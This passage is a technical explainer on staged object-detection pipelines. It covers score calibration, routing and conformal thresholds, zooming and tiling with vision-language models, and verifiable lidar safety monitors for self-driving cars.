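Their alternative is a similarity that, for boxes of equal size, depends only on the distance between centres: exp(−distance / 15.6), with the distance in pixels. Of the boxes that fail the IoU test and have no other person nearby to confuse the match, 83.8% count as correct by this measure. But the measure is lenient. A box displaced 10 pixels sideways from a 4-pixel-wide person doesn't touch the person, yet its similarity is 0.53, above Zhang and Su's limit of 0.5. The median displacement in their data was 4.5 pixels, so many of these boxes probably were on target.

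### Scores under changed conditions

A developer calibrates scores on labelled images from one setting and then uses the detector in others. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured the effect of such a change on two driving detectors, one using cameras and the other lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They counted a detection as correct if its centre lay within 2 m of the real object's centre. They applied ten kinds of simulated corruption to the sensor data, each at three severity levels. The table gives D-ECE in percent, averaged over a range of score cut-offs.

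| Scores | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the detector produces them | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Recalibrated for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Recalibrated with a familiarity signal | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Recalibration on clean data still helped under corruption, but much less, and the lidar detector's error nearly quadrupled. The last row shows Beemelmanns and colleagues' method, which also adjusts each score based on how closely the detector's internal features resemble those of correct detections in training. It gained only about 0.2 points under corruption. It helped more when the camera detector was trained and calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore. In that test, D-ECE was 10.1% for the original scores, 5.1% after ordinary recalibration and 3.6% with their method.

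Recalibration can also increase calibration error. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the curve for their COCO detector on a different collection of photographs, its D-ECE rose from 12.8% to 14.2%. Choosing a method by its results on familiar data is also unreliable. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on medical models that process images and text together, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. For most of the models tested on images of diabetic eye disease, the two rankings were almost uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

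These experiments measured calibration, so they give little evidence about whether errors still had the lowest scores. If fog lowers every score by the same amount, a fixed threshold sends many more boxes to the second check, while a rule that sends the lowest-scoring 20% picks the same boxes as before. If fog lowers the scores of distant pedestrians more than those of nearby trucks, the order changes as well. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, warns that miscalibration can vary by class, scale or region, and that correcting it is hard without labelled images from the new setting.

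### Objects with no score

Let *a* be the share of real objects that the pipeline accepts from the first stage, *b* the share it routes to the second check, and *m* the share it misses. Every object falls into one of these groups, so *a* + *b* + *m* = 1. An object whose only box the pipeline drops for a very low score belongs in *m* too, since nothing examines it again. If the second check recovers a share *q* of the routed objects, then

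final recall = *a* + *bq* ≤ *a* + *b* = 1 − *m*

Suppose the pipeline accepts 60% of the objects, routes 20% and misses 20%, and the second check recovers 90% of those it receives. Final recall is 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.90, or 78%. A perfect second check would raise recall to only 80%. Routing half of the missed objects too would raise recall to 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 87%, with the same second check.

Calibration measures do not reflect *m*, because they compare scores with outcomes only for the boxes that exist. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the neglect of missed objects as a drawback of several measures for detectors, including LaECE. The detector that missed nearly everyone in the night images of *AegisBench* could still have had perfectly calibrated scores for the boxes it drew.

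Final recall cannot exceed 1 − *m* unless the pipeline examines places where it has no box to route. The only other way to raise this limit is to reduce *m*.

### Lowering the first threshold

Most detectors produce many boxes with very low scores, which the software normally discards. Keeping more of them moves objects from *m* to *b*, but also sends more false boxes to the second check.

AP does not help in choosing how many low-scoring boxes to keep. Kuzucu and colleagues found that all five of their detectors had their highest AP when they kept every box, since extra low-scoring boxes can add recall and do little harm to the ranking above them. They prefer a measure that adds up false boxes, missed objects and placement errors, then divides the sum by the total number of correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects.

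Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 finds 70 of 100 people and draws 20 false boxes, and with a threshold of 0.1 finds 85 and draws 300 false boxes. Leaving out placement errors, the error measure is 50/120, or 0.42, at the higher threshold and 315/400, or 0.79, at the lower one. The higher threshold is therefore much better for a detector working alone. In a staged pipeline, though, most false boxes only lead to an extra check. The lower threshold adds 295 boxes, 15 of them real people. With the penalties from the earlier search example, 100 for an overlooked hiker and 1 for a second look, the lower threshold is worthwhile if the second check recovers more than about 20% of those 15 people. If the check also wrongly confirms 5% of the extra false boxes, and each confirmation leads to a wasted trip with a penalty of 10, the share it must recover rises to 29%.

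This remedy stops working when the detector's list runs out. For YOLO11n on the mountain search photographs, no threshold could bring recall above 81%.

### Searching again for expected parts

When the expected contents of an image are known in advance, a pipeline can run a second check if something appears to be missing. *Intelligent Image Search Algorithms Fusing Visual Large Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this for traffic-camera pictures of vehicles. The first stage, YOLO11n, looks for ten items, including the licence plate, the maker's emblem, the wing mirrors and the driver's cabin. The pipeline accepts any item detected with a score above 0.6. For every other item, it discards any low-scoring boxes and sends the whole image to Qwen-VL-Plus, a vision-language model, with a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a licence plate in this image?" If the reply is unclear, the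 pipeline repeats the question with a hint about where to look or what the part looks like.

Averaged over the ten items, recall rose from 83.1% to 89.6% and precision fell from 91.7% to 90.4%. Recall rose from 73% to 97% for the emblem and from 79% to 95% for the left mirror. Wang and colleagues measured this on the same 400 or so validation images they used to improve the questions, so the results are probably better than they would be on new images.

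A larger problem is that most of these parts appear in almost every picture. The published rates imply that the emblem was visible in about 98% of the images, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right more often than the pipeline, which was right 95% of the time. The driver's cabin is a better test, because the rates imply that 67 images did not show it. The detector alone wrongly reported a cabin in 15 of those, and the full pipeline did so in 60. The full pipeline raised recall from 87% to 99%, but accuracy fell slightly. Much of the gain in recall may therefore come from a tendency to answer "yes".

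Other vision-language models have the same tendency. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked five models about objects that were absent but plausible, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game. The models correctly answered "no" in 55% to 87% of cases, compared with 77% to 98% for absent objects unrelated to the scene. When the question implied that the object was there, as in "What logo appears on the baseball cap?", they rejected the premise in only 5% to 65% of cases. The models were fairly small, and Qwen-VL-Plus was not among them. The labels also have the kind of gap discussed here, because the labelling procedure marks an object as absent whenever its first-stage model returns no score, so some of the "absent" objects may have been in the picture. Still, the results are relevant to searches for expected parts, which involve the same kind of question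 about things that are usually there.

Wang and colleagues argue that the design keeps the cost down because the language model runs only for parts that the detector failed to find, but they give no times or prices. One of the ten items is objects on the dashboard, and the detector's published rates imply that it reported these in only 15 images. The language model would then have to examine at least 96% of the images. The paper leaves the pipeline's result for dashboard objects blank, but the averages imply a recall of about 7%, compared with 9% for the detector alone, so either the second search didn't help with this item or Wang and colleagues didn't apply it.

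The method also needs a list of what should be present. A car should have a licence plate, but a frame of mountainside may not contain a hiker, so searching again for missed hikers would mean sending every apparently empty frame to the second check.

### Looking where an object would matter

A driving system has another source of information about where to look, which is its own planner. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the planner to select parts of the image for a closer look, including parts where the detector found nothing. Their method works as follows:

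1. A detector processes the whole frame, shrunk to 320 pixels on its longer side. From the resulting boxes, a planner chooses to keep going, slow down or brake hard.
2. The method considers a hypothetical object the size of a vehicle at each point of a grid on the road ahead, and marks the points where that object would change the planner's choice.
3. It also marks the boxes that justify the current choice, since a false or misplaced box can cause needless braking.
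4. The same detector processes the marked regions again, at the scale of a 960-pixel frame. The new boxes replace the old ones there, and the planner chooses again.
5. If the new choice marks regions that the detector has not yet re-examined, the method repeats the last steps, up to three rounds in all.

The planner in the main experiments calculates the deceleration needed to stop short of each object in the car's path, up to 80 m ahead. It slows the car if the largest value is at least 1.0 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². For a stationary obstacle at distance *d* and a car travelling at speed *v*, the value is *v*²/2*d*. At 15 m/s on an apparently empty road, an obstacle anywhere within the 80 m would change the action, so the method re-examines that whole strip. If the detector has found an obstacle 40 m ahead, which requires 2.8 m/s², the car is already slowing. Only an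 unseen obstacle within about 32 m would then require hard braking, so the strip shrinks to that length. Once the car is braking hard, no additional obstacle could change the action, and the method re-examines only the boxes that caused the braking.

Pham and colleagues prove that, for this planner and one other type, the method leads to the same action as running the detector on the whole frame at 960 pixels. They assume that the detector finds the same objects in a crop as in the whole frame, and that the crops cover every object that would change the action. Real images meet both conditions only approximately. The guarantee also doesn't cover objects that the detector misses at 960 pixels.

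On three collections of driving images, the method gave the same action as the 960-pixel detector in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using 22% to 27% as many pixels. Most frames required no braking, which made agreement easy. In frames that required braking, agreement was 95% to 96%, compared with 88% to 91% when the detector ran on the whole frame at 512 pixels, which uses slightly more pixels than the method.

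The result for missed objects matters most for routing. In the three collections, the method found 41%, 51% and 75% of the objects that required braking and that the 320-pixel pass missed. Randomly placed crops of the same size found only 8% to 18%. When Pham and colleagues chose the crops by the detector's uncertainty instead, the pipeline corrected fewer wrong actions than the plain 512-pixel frame did. In the collection where the method found 41%, the 960-pixel detector itself must have found fewer than half of these objects, so finding many of the rest would require a better second check.

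Re-examining existing boxes still improved the choice of action more than searching for missed objects did. The full method corrected 87% to 92% of the frames in which the first pass led to a different action than the 960-pixel detector did. This share fell by 5 to 11 percentage points without the search for missed objects, and to between 39% and 44% without the re-examination.

Judged against human labels, the method braked without need less often than the 960-pixel detector but caught slightly fewer of the episodes that required braking, 64.8% against 67.9% on average. With a planner that warns of short times to collision, it did no better than the 512-pixel frame. Pham and colleagues note that the saving depends on how much of the image matters to the planner. A car's braking depends on a narrow strip of road, but in an aerial search, a person anywhere in the image would change what the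 rescuers do, so the method would have to re-examine the whole frame.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting a threshold so that some kind of loss stays below a chosen limit on average. It doesn't require calibrated scores. To limit missed objects, a team collects *n* labelled images and works out, for each possible threshold λ, the loss *L*ᵢ(λ): the share of the objects in image *i* that have no correct box scoring at least λ. This loss can only fall as the threshold falls. For a limit α, the team then takes the highest threshold for which

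(*L*₁(λ) + … + *L*ₙ(λ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next image is at most α. The extra 1 in the sum is the loss on that image if the detector misses everything in it. With 99 labelled images and an α of 10%, the losses on the labelled images can total at most 9, an average of 9.1%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability: every ordering of the labelled images and the next one must be equally likely. The next image is then like a random draw from all *n* + 1, and its expected loss is the average loss over those images. A threshold set on daytime images carries no guarantee at night. The method also doesn't find objects for which the detector has no box. If a detector's complete list leaves out 19% of the objects in an average image, no threshold will meet a limit of 10%, and the team will have to send whole frames to the second check or use a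 better detector.

The guarantee covers an average, so it can hold while the pipeline fails badly for a subgroup. Suppose 90% of the images are taken in daylight, with a loss of 2%, and 10% at dusk, with a loss of 60%. The average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 7.8%, which is within a 10% limit, although the detector misses most people at dusk. Empty frames can also hide failures. If nine frames in ten contain nobody and count as a loss of zero, an average loss of 5% over all frames allows the detector to miss half the people in the remaining frames. A team searching for people should therefore set the limit on frames that contain someone.

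Calibration averages have the same weakness. In an example from *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), applying a single correction to all boxes gave a lower overall calibration error (1.1%) than accounting for each box's position and size (2.2%), but it did worse when the researchers mapped the error across the image.

A team can restore the guarantee for a subgroup by setting a separate threshold using only labelled images from that subgroup. This takes more labelling, because the extra 1 has a larger effect in a small sample. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 images from each subgroup, even if the detector misses nothing in them. The pipeline must also be able to tell which subgroup a new image belongs to. It can identify dusk frames by the time of day, but it can't identify frames with half-hidden hikers until something has found the hikers.

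## What makes the second check stronger

The second check can be stronger than the first stage because it is more accurate, either on average across all inputs or on the cases the pipeline sends it. It can also be stronger because it is easier to verify, meaning that an engineer can work out in advance when its answers will be right, even if it answers a narrower question.

A check can have one of these strengths without the others. In Ratul and colleagues' most accurate cascade, the last model did much worse on the hard images that reached it than on the full test set. A specialist model can be worse than the first stage on average but better on cases in its specialty. A monitor for a self-driving car can have code short enough for an engineer to check every line, yet be unable to tell a paper bag from a rock.

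A second check improves a pipeline only through its accuracy on the routed cases, but benchmarks usually report average accuracy. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the second check corrected 48 errors and made none of the 140 correct outputs it received wrong. If it had made 5% of them wrong, it would have removed 41 errors overall. If it had made 35% wrong, it would have added 49 errors and left the pipeline with one more error than it had without the check.

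### When two checks make the same errors

Suppose two detectors examine the same images and each misses 10% of the objects. If they err independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. The general formula, for miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation ρ, is

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between two variables that equal 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. If both miss rates are 10% and ρ is 0.5, the square root is 0.09, and the probability that both detectors miss an object is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The second detector therefore misses 0.055/0.10, or 55%, of the objects that the first misses. It recovers the other 45%, whereas a designer who relied on its overall 10% miss rate would expect it to recover 90%.

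The correlation between two checks' misses is harder to interpret when their miss rates differ. If one check misses 20% of the objects and the other misses 5%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.46, which it reaches when the first check misses every object that the second one misses.

Even dissimilar models can share errors, because some images are hard for both. In an invented example, 10% of the objects are in shadow, and two detectors each miss 73% of those and 3% of the rest. Each detector then misses 10% overall. Even if the detectors err independently within each group, they miss about 5.4% of the objects in common, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49 between their misses.

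Training data is one source of shared difficulty. If two detectors were trained only on daytime rescue scenes, neither was trained on night images. Image resolution is another source. If the software shrinks a frame until a hiker is two pixels tall, the lost detail is unavailable to every model that receives the frame.

Errors in the labels also make different detectors appear to miss the same obstacles. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) inspected 163 apparent misses by a lidar algorithm and attributed 153 to labelled boxes that were misplaced or larger than the real obstacle. Other accurate detectors would tend to be scored as missing the same boxes.

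Average accuracies do not show how far two checks' errors overlap, but one recent experiment allows a rough estimate. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) tested several vision-language models on 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. The models received each photo whole and, separately, as an overview followed by four or nine tiles cut from the original. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, got 245 questions wrong with the whole photo and 158 wrong with tiles. If these errors were independent, it would have got about 64 wrong both ways.

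The actual number was about twice that. Vohra and Xu report that switching to tiles made between 8 and 37 right answers wrong for each model, so Haiku must have got between 121 and 150 questions wrong with both the whole photo and the tiles. The correlation between the two sets of errors was therefore between about 0.43 and 0.66. With tiles, Haiku got 26% of all questions wrong, but 49% to 61% of those it had got wrong with the whole photo. Both sets of answers came from the same model, so two unrelated models may share fewer errors.

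When the second check uses a different model, published averages don't show how many errors it would correct or how many right answers it would spoil. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, got 166 of the same questions wrong with the whole photo. It could have corrected as few as 79 of Haiku's 245 errors and spoiled no right answers, or corrected all 245 and spoiled 166. A team can count both for its own pair of models by running them on the same labelled images.

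### A larger model on the same pixels

The simplest second check runs a larger model on the image the first stage processed. The table gives the percent accuracy of the small and middle tiers of Claude and Google's Gemini on the 601 questions. In the two-step zoom, the model first names the region it needs, then receives a crop of that region from the original image along with an overview.

| Model | Whole photo | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
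|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (small) | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (middle) | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |

With the whole photo, moving up a tier gained 13.2 points for Claude and 9.5 for Gemini. Giving the small model tiles instead gained 14.5 points for Claude and 12.0 for Gemini, so a closer look helped about as much as a larger model. The middle-tier models with tiles or zoom scored highest, so the two methods also combine well. The two Gemini models belong to different generations, so size may not be the only difference between them.

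Vohra and Xu also tested how large text had to be for the models to read it, using five-character codes printed at ten sizes on plain backgrounds. On an image 8,000 pixels wide, Haiku needed capital letters 14.4 pixels tall to read half of the codes, and Sonnet needed 12.0. When the researchers shrank the image to the stricter size limit of earlier Claude models, Haiku needed 24.8 pixels and Sonnet 21.3. The number of pixels the model received therefore mattered more than the choice between Haiku and Sonnet. When the letters were less than half of a model's readable size, none of the seven models in the study read any codes correctly.

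A better model can still get more from the same input. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, asked models to mark every copy of a symbol on 34 architectural drawings. Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 both receive a whole image as about 1,090 tokens, the small units a vision-language model uses to represent a picture. Gemini 3.8 found 62% of the symbols in an average drawing and Gemini 4 found 85%, so the older model had failed to use some of the detail in its input.

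### A closer look at the image

No model can recover detail that is missing from its input. Claude accepts at most 2,576 pixels on an image's longer side, so a car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000-pixel drone photo shrinks to about 6 pixels. Shi and colleagues prove that enlarging the shrunken image, or drawing a grid over it, adds no information about the objects, although enlargement can make the remaining detail easier for a model to use. A crop from the original image can restore the lost detail.

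In Vohra and Xu's experiment, tiling did more than undo the shrinking. For 304 of the questions, Claude received the photo at full size, and tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Vohra and Xu suggest that a small object is easier to find when it fills more of the image. Shi and colleagues separate this into the number of tokens an object spans and how much the model has to search and report in one call.

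They define the first quantity as

*S* = *m* × *s* / *t*

where *m* is the object's side in original pixels, *s* is the scale after all shrinking and *t* is the side of a token in pixels. One drawing in their set measures 11,236 by 7,698 pixels and contains symbols 74 pixels wide. After shrinking, the symbols are about 13 pixels wide, and with 32-pixel tokens *S* is 0.40. On test images that the researchers composed themselves, the value at which a model found half of the objects ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28, depending on the model. They recommend at least 1.5, which means an object about 48 pixels wide in the image the model receives, or 42 pixels for Claude, whose tokens are smaller.

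Showing a whole image at a given *S* takes at least (area of the image / area of the object) × *S*² tokens, so doubling *S* quadruples this minimum. The drawing in the example needs about 35,000 tokens at an *S* of 1.5, compared with the 2,500 it uses when sent whole. This is why a pipeline would zoom in on a few routed places rather than on everything.

Giving a model more tokens per object does not help when it has too much to process at once. Shi and colleagues packed eight tiles of a drawing into one call to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, without changing the size of the symbols. Recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47, although half of the packed calls had four or fewer symbols to report. On their composed images, Qwen3-VL, an open model, found both objects when there were two but only 22% of them when there were 96. A second check may therefore do better if it receives its crops one at a time rather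 than all together.

Splitting an image can also lower recall. A common method rescales every drawing so that its symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles of 1,024 pixels. On a large drawing, this makes the symbols larger than they would be if the image were sent whole. On a small drawing whose symbols were already large, it shrank them from 2.86 tokens to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Across the study, tiling that shrank large symbols lowered recall in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data, and 12 of those losses were statistically significant.

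Shi and colleagues prove that splitting an image into tiles can't lower expected recall if objects appear no smaller in any tile than in the whole image, and neighbouring tiles overlap by at least the size of an object. Without the overlap, a boundary can cut an object in two, as a plain two-by-two split did to 9% to 19% of the objects in their data. The proof assumes that, on average, a model does no worse with more tokens per object or less surrounding content.

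Most of the tests supported those assumptions, but OpenAI's models sometimes did worse when given larger images. On 14 full drawings, GPT-5.6's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.89 on images 1,600 pixels wide to 0.33 in its high-resolution mode. A team planning to use a high-resolution mode as its second check should first compare it with the ordinary mode on a few images.

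A splitting rule that meets the proof's conditions raised recall significantly in five of ten combinations of model and data. Gemini 3.8 gained the most in absolute terms, from 0.62 to 0.90 on the drawings. GPT-6.1 rose only from 0.97 to 1.00, which could be chance, and used 8.6 times as many tokens. The closer look is most useful where objects got too few tokens in the first look, which a caller can calculate from the image and object sizes before making any call.

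Vohra and Xu tried unsuccessfully to turn such a calculation into a routing rule. Their rule zoomed in only if a detail 16 pixels tall would be unreadable after the service had shrunk the photo. For Claude and Gemini, it sent at least 96% of the photos whole and scored 11 to 14 points lower than tiles did. In the one set of questions where they knew the targets' sizes, the median target was 36 pixels across its shorter side, and tiles still added 8 to 18 points. The size at which a model can read text half the time is evidently a poor guide to what it needs to answer a question about an object.

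The model's own reply was a better guide to when tiles were needed, but only for Claude. On questions that the models answered correctly with tiles but not with the whole photo, Haiku's whole-photo reply was unsure in 91% of cases and Sonnet's in 95%, meaning that the model either said it could not tell or gave a confidence below 70 out of 100. The two Gemini models were unsure in 52% and 57% of cases and gave a confident wrong answer in the rest. Using tiles only after an unsure reply brought Haiku to 72.4% accuracy and Sonnet to 82.9%, within 1.4 points of using tiles every time, with 62% to 70% of the tokens. With Gemini, the same rule fell 2.7 to 3.7 points short of using tiles every time, because too many of the errors came with high confidence.

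### Asking a model to confirm a claim

A second check can also take a claim and decide whether the image supports it. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *INSPECT*, built such a check for robots that inspect assembled machines. Given a claim, such as that a certain gear sits fully in its slot, the check gathers evidence from a detector and from estimates of geometry and spatial relations. It then scores how strongly the evidence supports the claim and how strongly it contradicts it. If neither score is both high enough and clearly ahead of the other, the check reports that the evidence is insufficient.

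Wen and colleagues compared this verifier with a small, four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on 60 video frames, each paired with one claim. The frame supported the claim in 20 cases, contradicted it in 20, and was not enough to decide it in the other 20. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Check | Supported claims confirmed (of 20) | Contradicted claims caught (of 20) | Other claims wrongly confirmed (of 40) |
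|---|---|---|---|
| INSPECT's verifier | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 13 | 0 | 12 |

The verifier caught 11 of the 20 contradicted claims. The vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, caught none, even when given a description of the assembly procedure. This failure resembles the tendency to answer "yes" in the studies by Wang and colleagues and by Khayatan and colleagues. It is especially harmful after routing, because doubtful claims are more often false. If three in four routed claims should not be confirmed and these rates held, only 42% of Qwen3-VL's confirmations would be right, compared with 86% of the verifier's.

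Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of how good the verifier is. The 95% interval for the true catch rate is about 32% to 77% for a check that caught 11 of 20, and 0% to 17% for one that caught none. The evidence that the two checks differ is stronger, because if they were equally good, all 11 disagreements would favor the same one only about once in a thousand tries.

These calculations assume that the 20 cases are independent, but they may not be, because the recordings came from only 37 videos. The verifier also had the advantage of being trained and tuned on similar recordings, while Qwen3-VL was a small general model used without such training or tuning. The result therefore gives little evidence of how larger vision-language models would do.

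On all 1,315 labelled states in the videos, the verifier confirmed 42% of the supported claims and wrongly confirmed 5.3% of the others. Averaging its judgement over earlier frames reduced these rates to 33% and 1.7%. The verifier left most supported claims unconfirmed, so a pipeline that used it would need someone else to settle them.

When the evidence is insufficient, INSPECT can choose another viewpoint. Wen and colleagues tested this on recordings of people assembling angle grinders, with a separate model classifying the state of each part. In 1,068 trials, the system took 82 extra looks after the model had given no decision. These led to 40 right decisions and 29 wrong ones, and left 13 cases undecided. The share of trials with a correct decision rose from 50.6% to 54.3%, but the extra looks did more harm than good if one wrong decision does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as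 one right decision does good.

A better view does not guarantee a better decision either. On gearboxes, human raters judged that 34.8% of the starting views and 41.7% of the views INSPECT chose showed enough to settle the claim, but the verifier made no additional correct decisions from the new views.

### Small monitors that check evidence

All the checks so far are learned models or depend on one, so their reliability has to be measured, which is difficult for rare and serious failures. *Certified Control*, by Jeff Chow (not the author of the reject rule), Richmond and colleagues, cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The alternative is a check simple enough for engineers to prove that it works under stated conditions.

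Proofs about software are laborious, so the program has to be small. Proving the correctness of seL4, the 10,000-line core of an operating system, took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work. A modern perception system is far larger, and nobody has a precise specification of what it should output for every image.

Chow and colleagues want a monitor that engineers can verify, that intervenes only when there is real danger, and that prevents accidents over a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a monitor which interprets the sensor data itself can't have all three properties. In snow, for example, lidar picks up many reflections from nearby flakes. A simple monitor that ignores scattered reflections may also ignore a motorcycle, while one that reacts to them brakes on an empty road. A monitor that can tell snow from motorcycles is too complex to verify.

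One solution uses the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. The main system may use any algorithm, but to keep driving it must give the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which readings to include but cannot forge them.

For driving straight ahead, the certificate is a set of lidar points from beyond the stopping distance. Each point shows that the laser beam got that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points span the lane and that the gaps between them are small. The main system can leave out reflections from snowflakes, because the remaining points still cover the lane. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves out the branch's reflections, the remaining points have too large a gap,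 and the monitor rejects the certificate.

The lidar monitor has 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller that produces the certificates. Chow and colleagues describe the monitor as potentially verifiable but do not report a proof. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor accepted certificates when the confetti left a clear path and rejected them when the controller had wrongly filtered out the cables.

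With the chosen gap size, an accepted certificate rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m. This minimum width grows in proportion to distance, reaching 90 cm at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At that distance, the certificate rules out a car but not a motorcycle. Smaller gaps would allow certificates to rule out narrower obstacles, but the certificates would be larger and take longer to check. A parking barrier can lie between two rows of laser beams and be missing from the data. The monitor also cannot distinguish a harmless obstacle from a dangerous one of the same size, and it relies on the sensors, brakes and steering working.

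Certificates are weaker for things that have no simple physical meaning, such as lane markings. For lane markings, the controller submits a camera image with the lane lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, a standard lane's width apart and in line with bright edges in the image. On recordings of real driving, the monitor caught several errors by openpilot, a lane-finding system, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars hid it.

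A strip of sunlight along a concrete barrier could pass all these checks. Chow and colleagues therefore added lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. But the monitor must accept the main system's calculation of where the ground is, so that part of the check relies on unverified software.

### A simpler detector beside the main one

Bansal and colleagues built the kind of monitor that Chow and colleagues had rejected, one that interprets lidar data itself. They made this possible by having it do much less. To avoid a collision, a car must determine how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road it must not cross, but not whether the obstacle is a truck or a wall.

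The safety layer runs an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. It follows the lidar points outward from the car in each direction and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and at the foot of an obstacle it jumps. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle. The safety layer then compares its obstacles with those found by the main system, a learned detector. If the detector has missed one and the car might hit it, the safety layer brakes.

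This check examines every lidar sweep, so it can catch missed objects without relying on a routing rule or the detector's scores.

Because the rule is geometric, engineers can calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at each distance. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, introduced this analysis. From the distance at which detection is certain follows a safe speed. A car travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *L* and a deceleration *a*, stops within *vL* + *v*²/2*a*. Setting this equal to the available distance *D* and solving for the speed gives

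*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

Bansal and colleagues' simulation used a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 10 milliseconds and the back of a car, 0.75 m high, as the obstacle. The limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which implies an available stopping distance of about 21 m. The safety layer's computation took about 8 milliseconds on average, within the assumed delay, but up to 48 in the worst case. A delay of 48 milliseconds would lower the limit only to about 17.4 m/s.

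Below that speed, the car is guaranteed not to hit a stationary obstacle that the main system has missed, as long as the obstacle is at least the set height. The guarantee holds only if the laser beams return properly, the obstacle is wide enough to reflect them, and at least one beam hits the road in front of it. Haze can cut a lidar's range to a tenth of normal, and dense fog can cut it to a hundredth. If the simulated sensor's range fell from 100 m to 10 m, the same formula would allow a speed of about 12 m/s.

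In a simulator, the researchers removed obstacles from the main detector's output and started the car at various speeds and distances. Below the limit, the outcomes were the same as with immediate braking, and above it there were more collisions. These tests support the calculation but do not show how often the two layers would fail together on a real road, because the researchers created the detector's misses artificially.

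Bansal and colleagues also ran the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's driving dataset, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 163 as missed. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had found but split into two boxes. By their count, that left no misses, but they were judging their own system, and the 7,565 obstacles are not independent tests because the same vehicles appear in frame after frame.

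The analysis covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the working system's later steps, which filter out noise and draw boundaries. The guarantee also does not cover obstacles moving towards the car, and the safety layer can only brake. If the main system has detected a deer and drives on, the safety layer does not intervene, even if a collision follows, because it can't determine whether swerving would be worse.

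## Accuracy by object size

The guarantees for the lidar monitors applied only to obstacles above a certain size. A learned detector has no such sharp limit, but its accuracy also falls as objects get smaller, and a single figure for all objects can hide how far it falls. Many detection studies therefore also report AP for each of the COCO benchmark's three size classes. An object is small if its area is under 32² pixels (1,024), medium up to 96² pixels (9,216), and large above that.

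*Towards Large-Scale Small Object Detection* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports that DyHead, then a leading detector, had an average precision on COCO's test images of 28.3% for small objects, 50.3% for medium ones and 57.5% for large ones. These figures do not show how many of the small objects DyHead drew a box around.

### How the evaluation code computes it

COCO's evaluation program calculates AP four times, once for all objects and once for each size class. According to the notes in the copy included with the computer-vision toolkit EasyCV, each calculation covers ten overlap (IoU) thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and 101 recall levels.

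When the program calculates AP for small objects, it keeps the larger ones but marks them as ignored. A predicted box that matches an ignored object counts as neither right nor wrong. Otherwise, every correct box around a large truck would count as a false alarm in the small-object score. A predicted box that matches nothing counts as wrong only if its area falls within the size class.

Suppose an image shows one large car and two small ones, and a detector draws five boxes:

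| Score | Box matches | Area of box (pixels) | In overall AP | In small-object AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Large car | 12,000 | right | ignored |
| 0.8 | Small car | 700 | right | right |
| 0.7 | Nothing | 5,000 | wrong | ignored |
| 0.6 | Nothing | 600 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.5 | Other small car | 800 | right | right |

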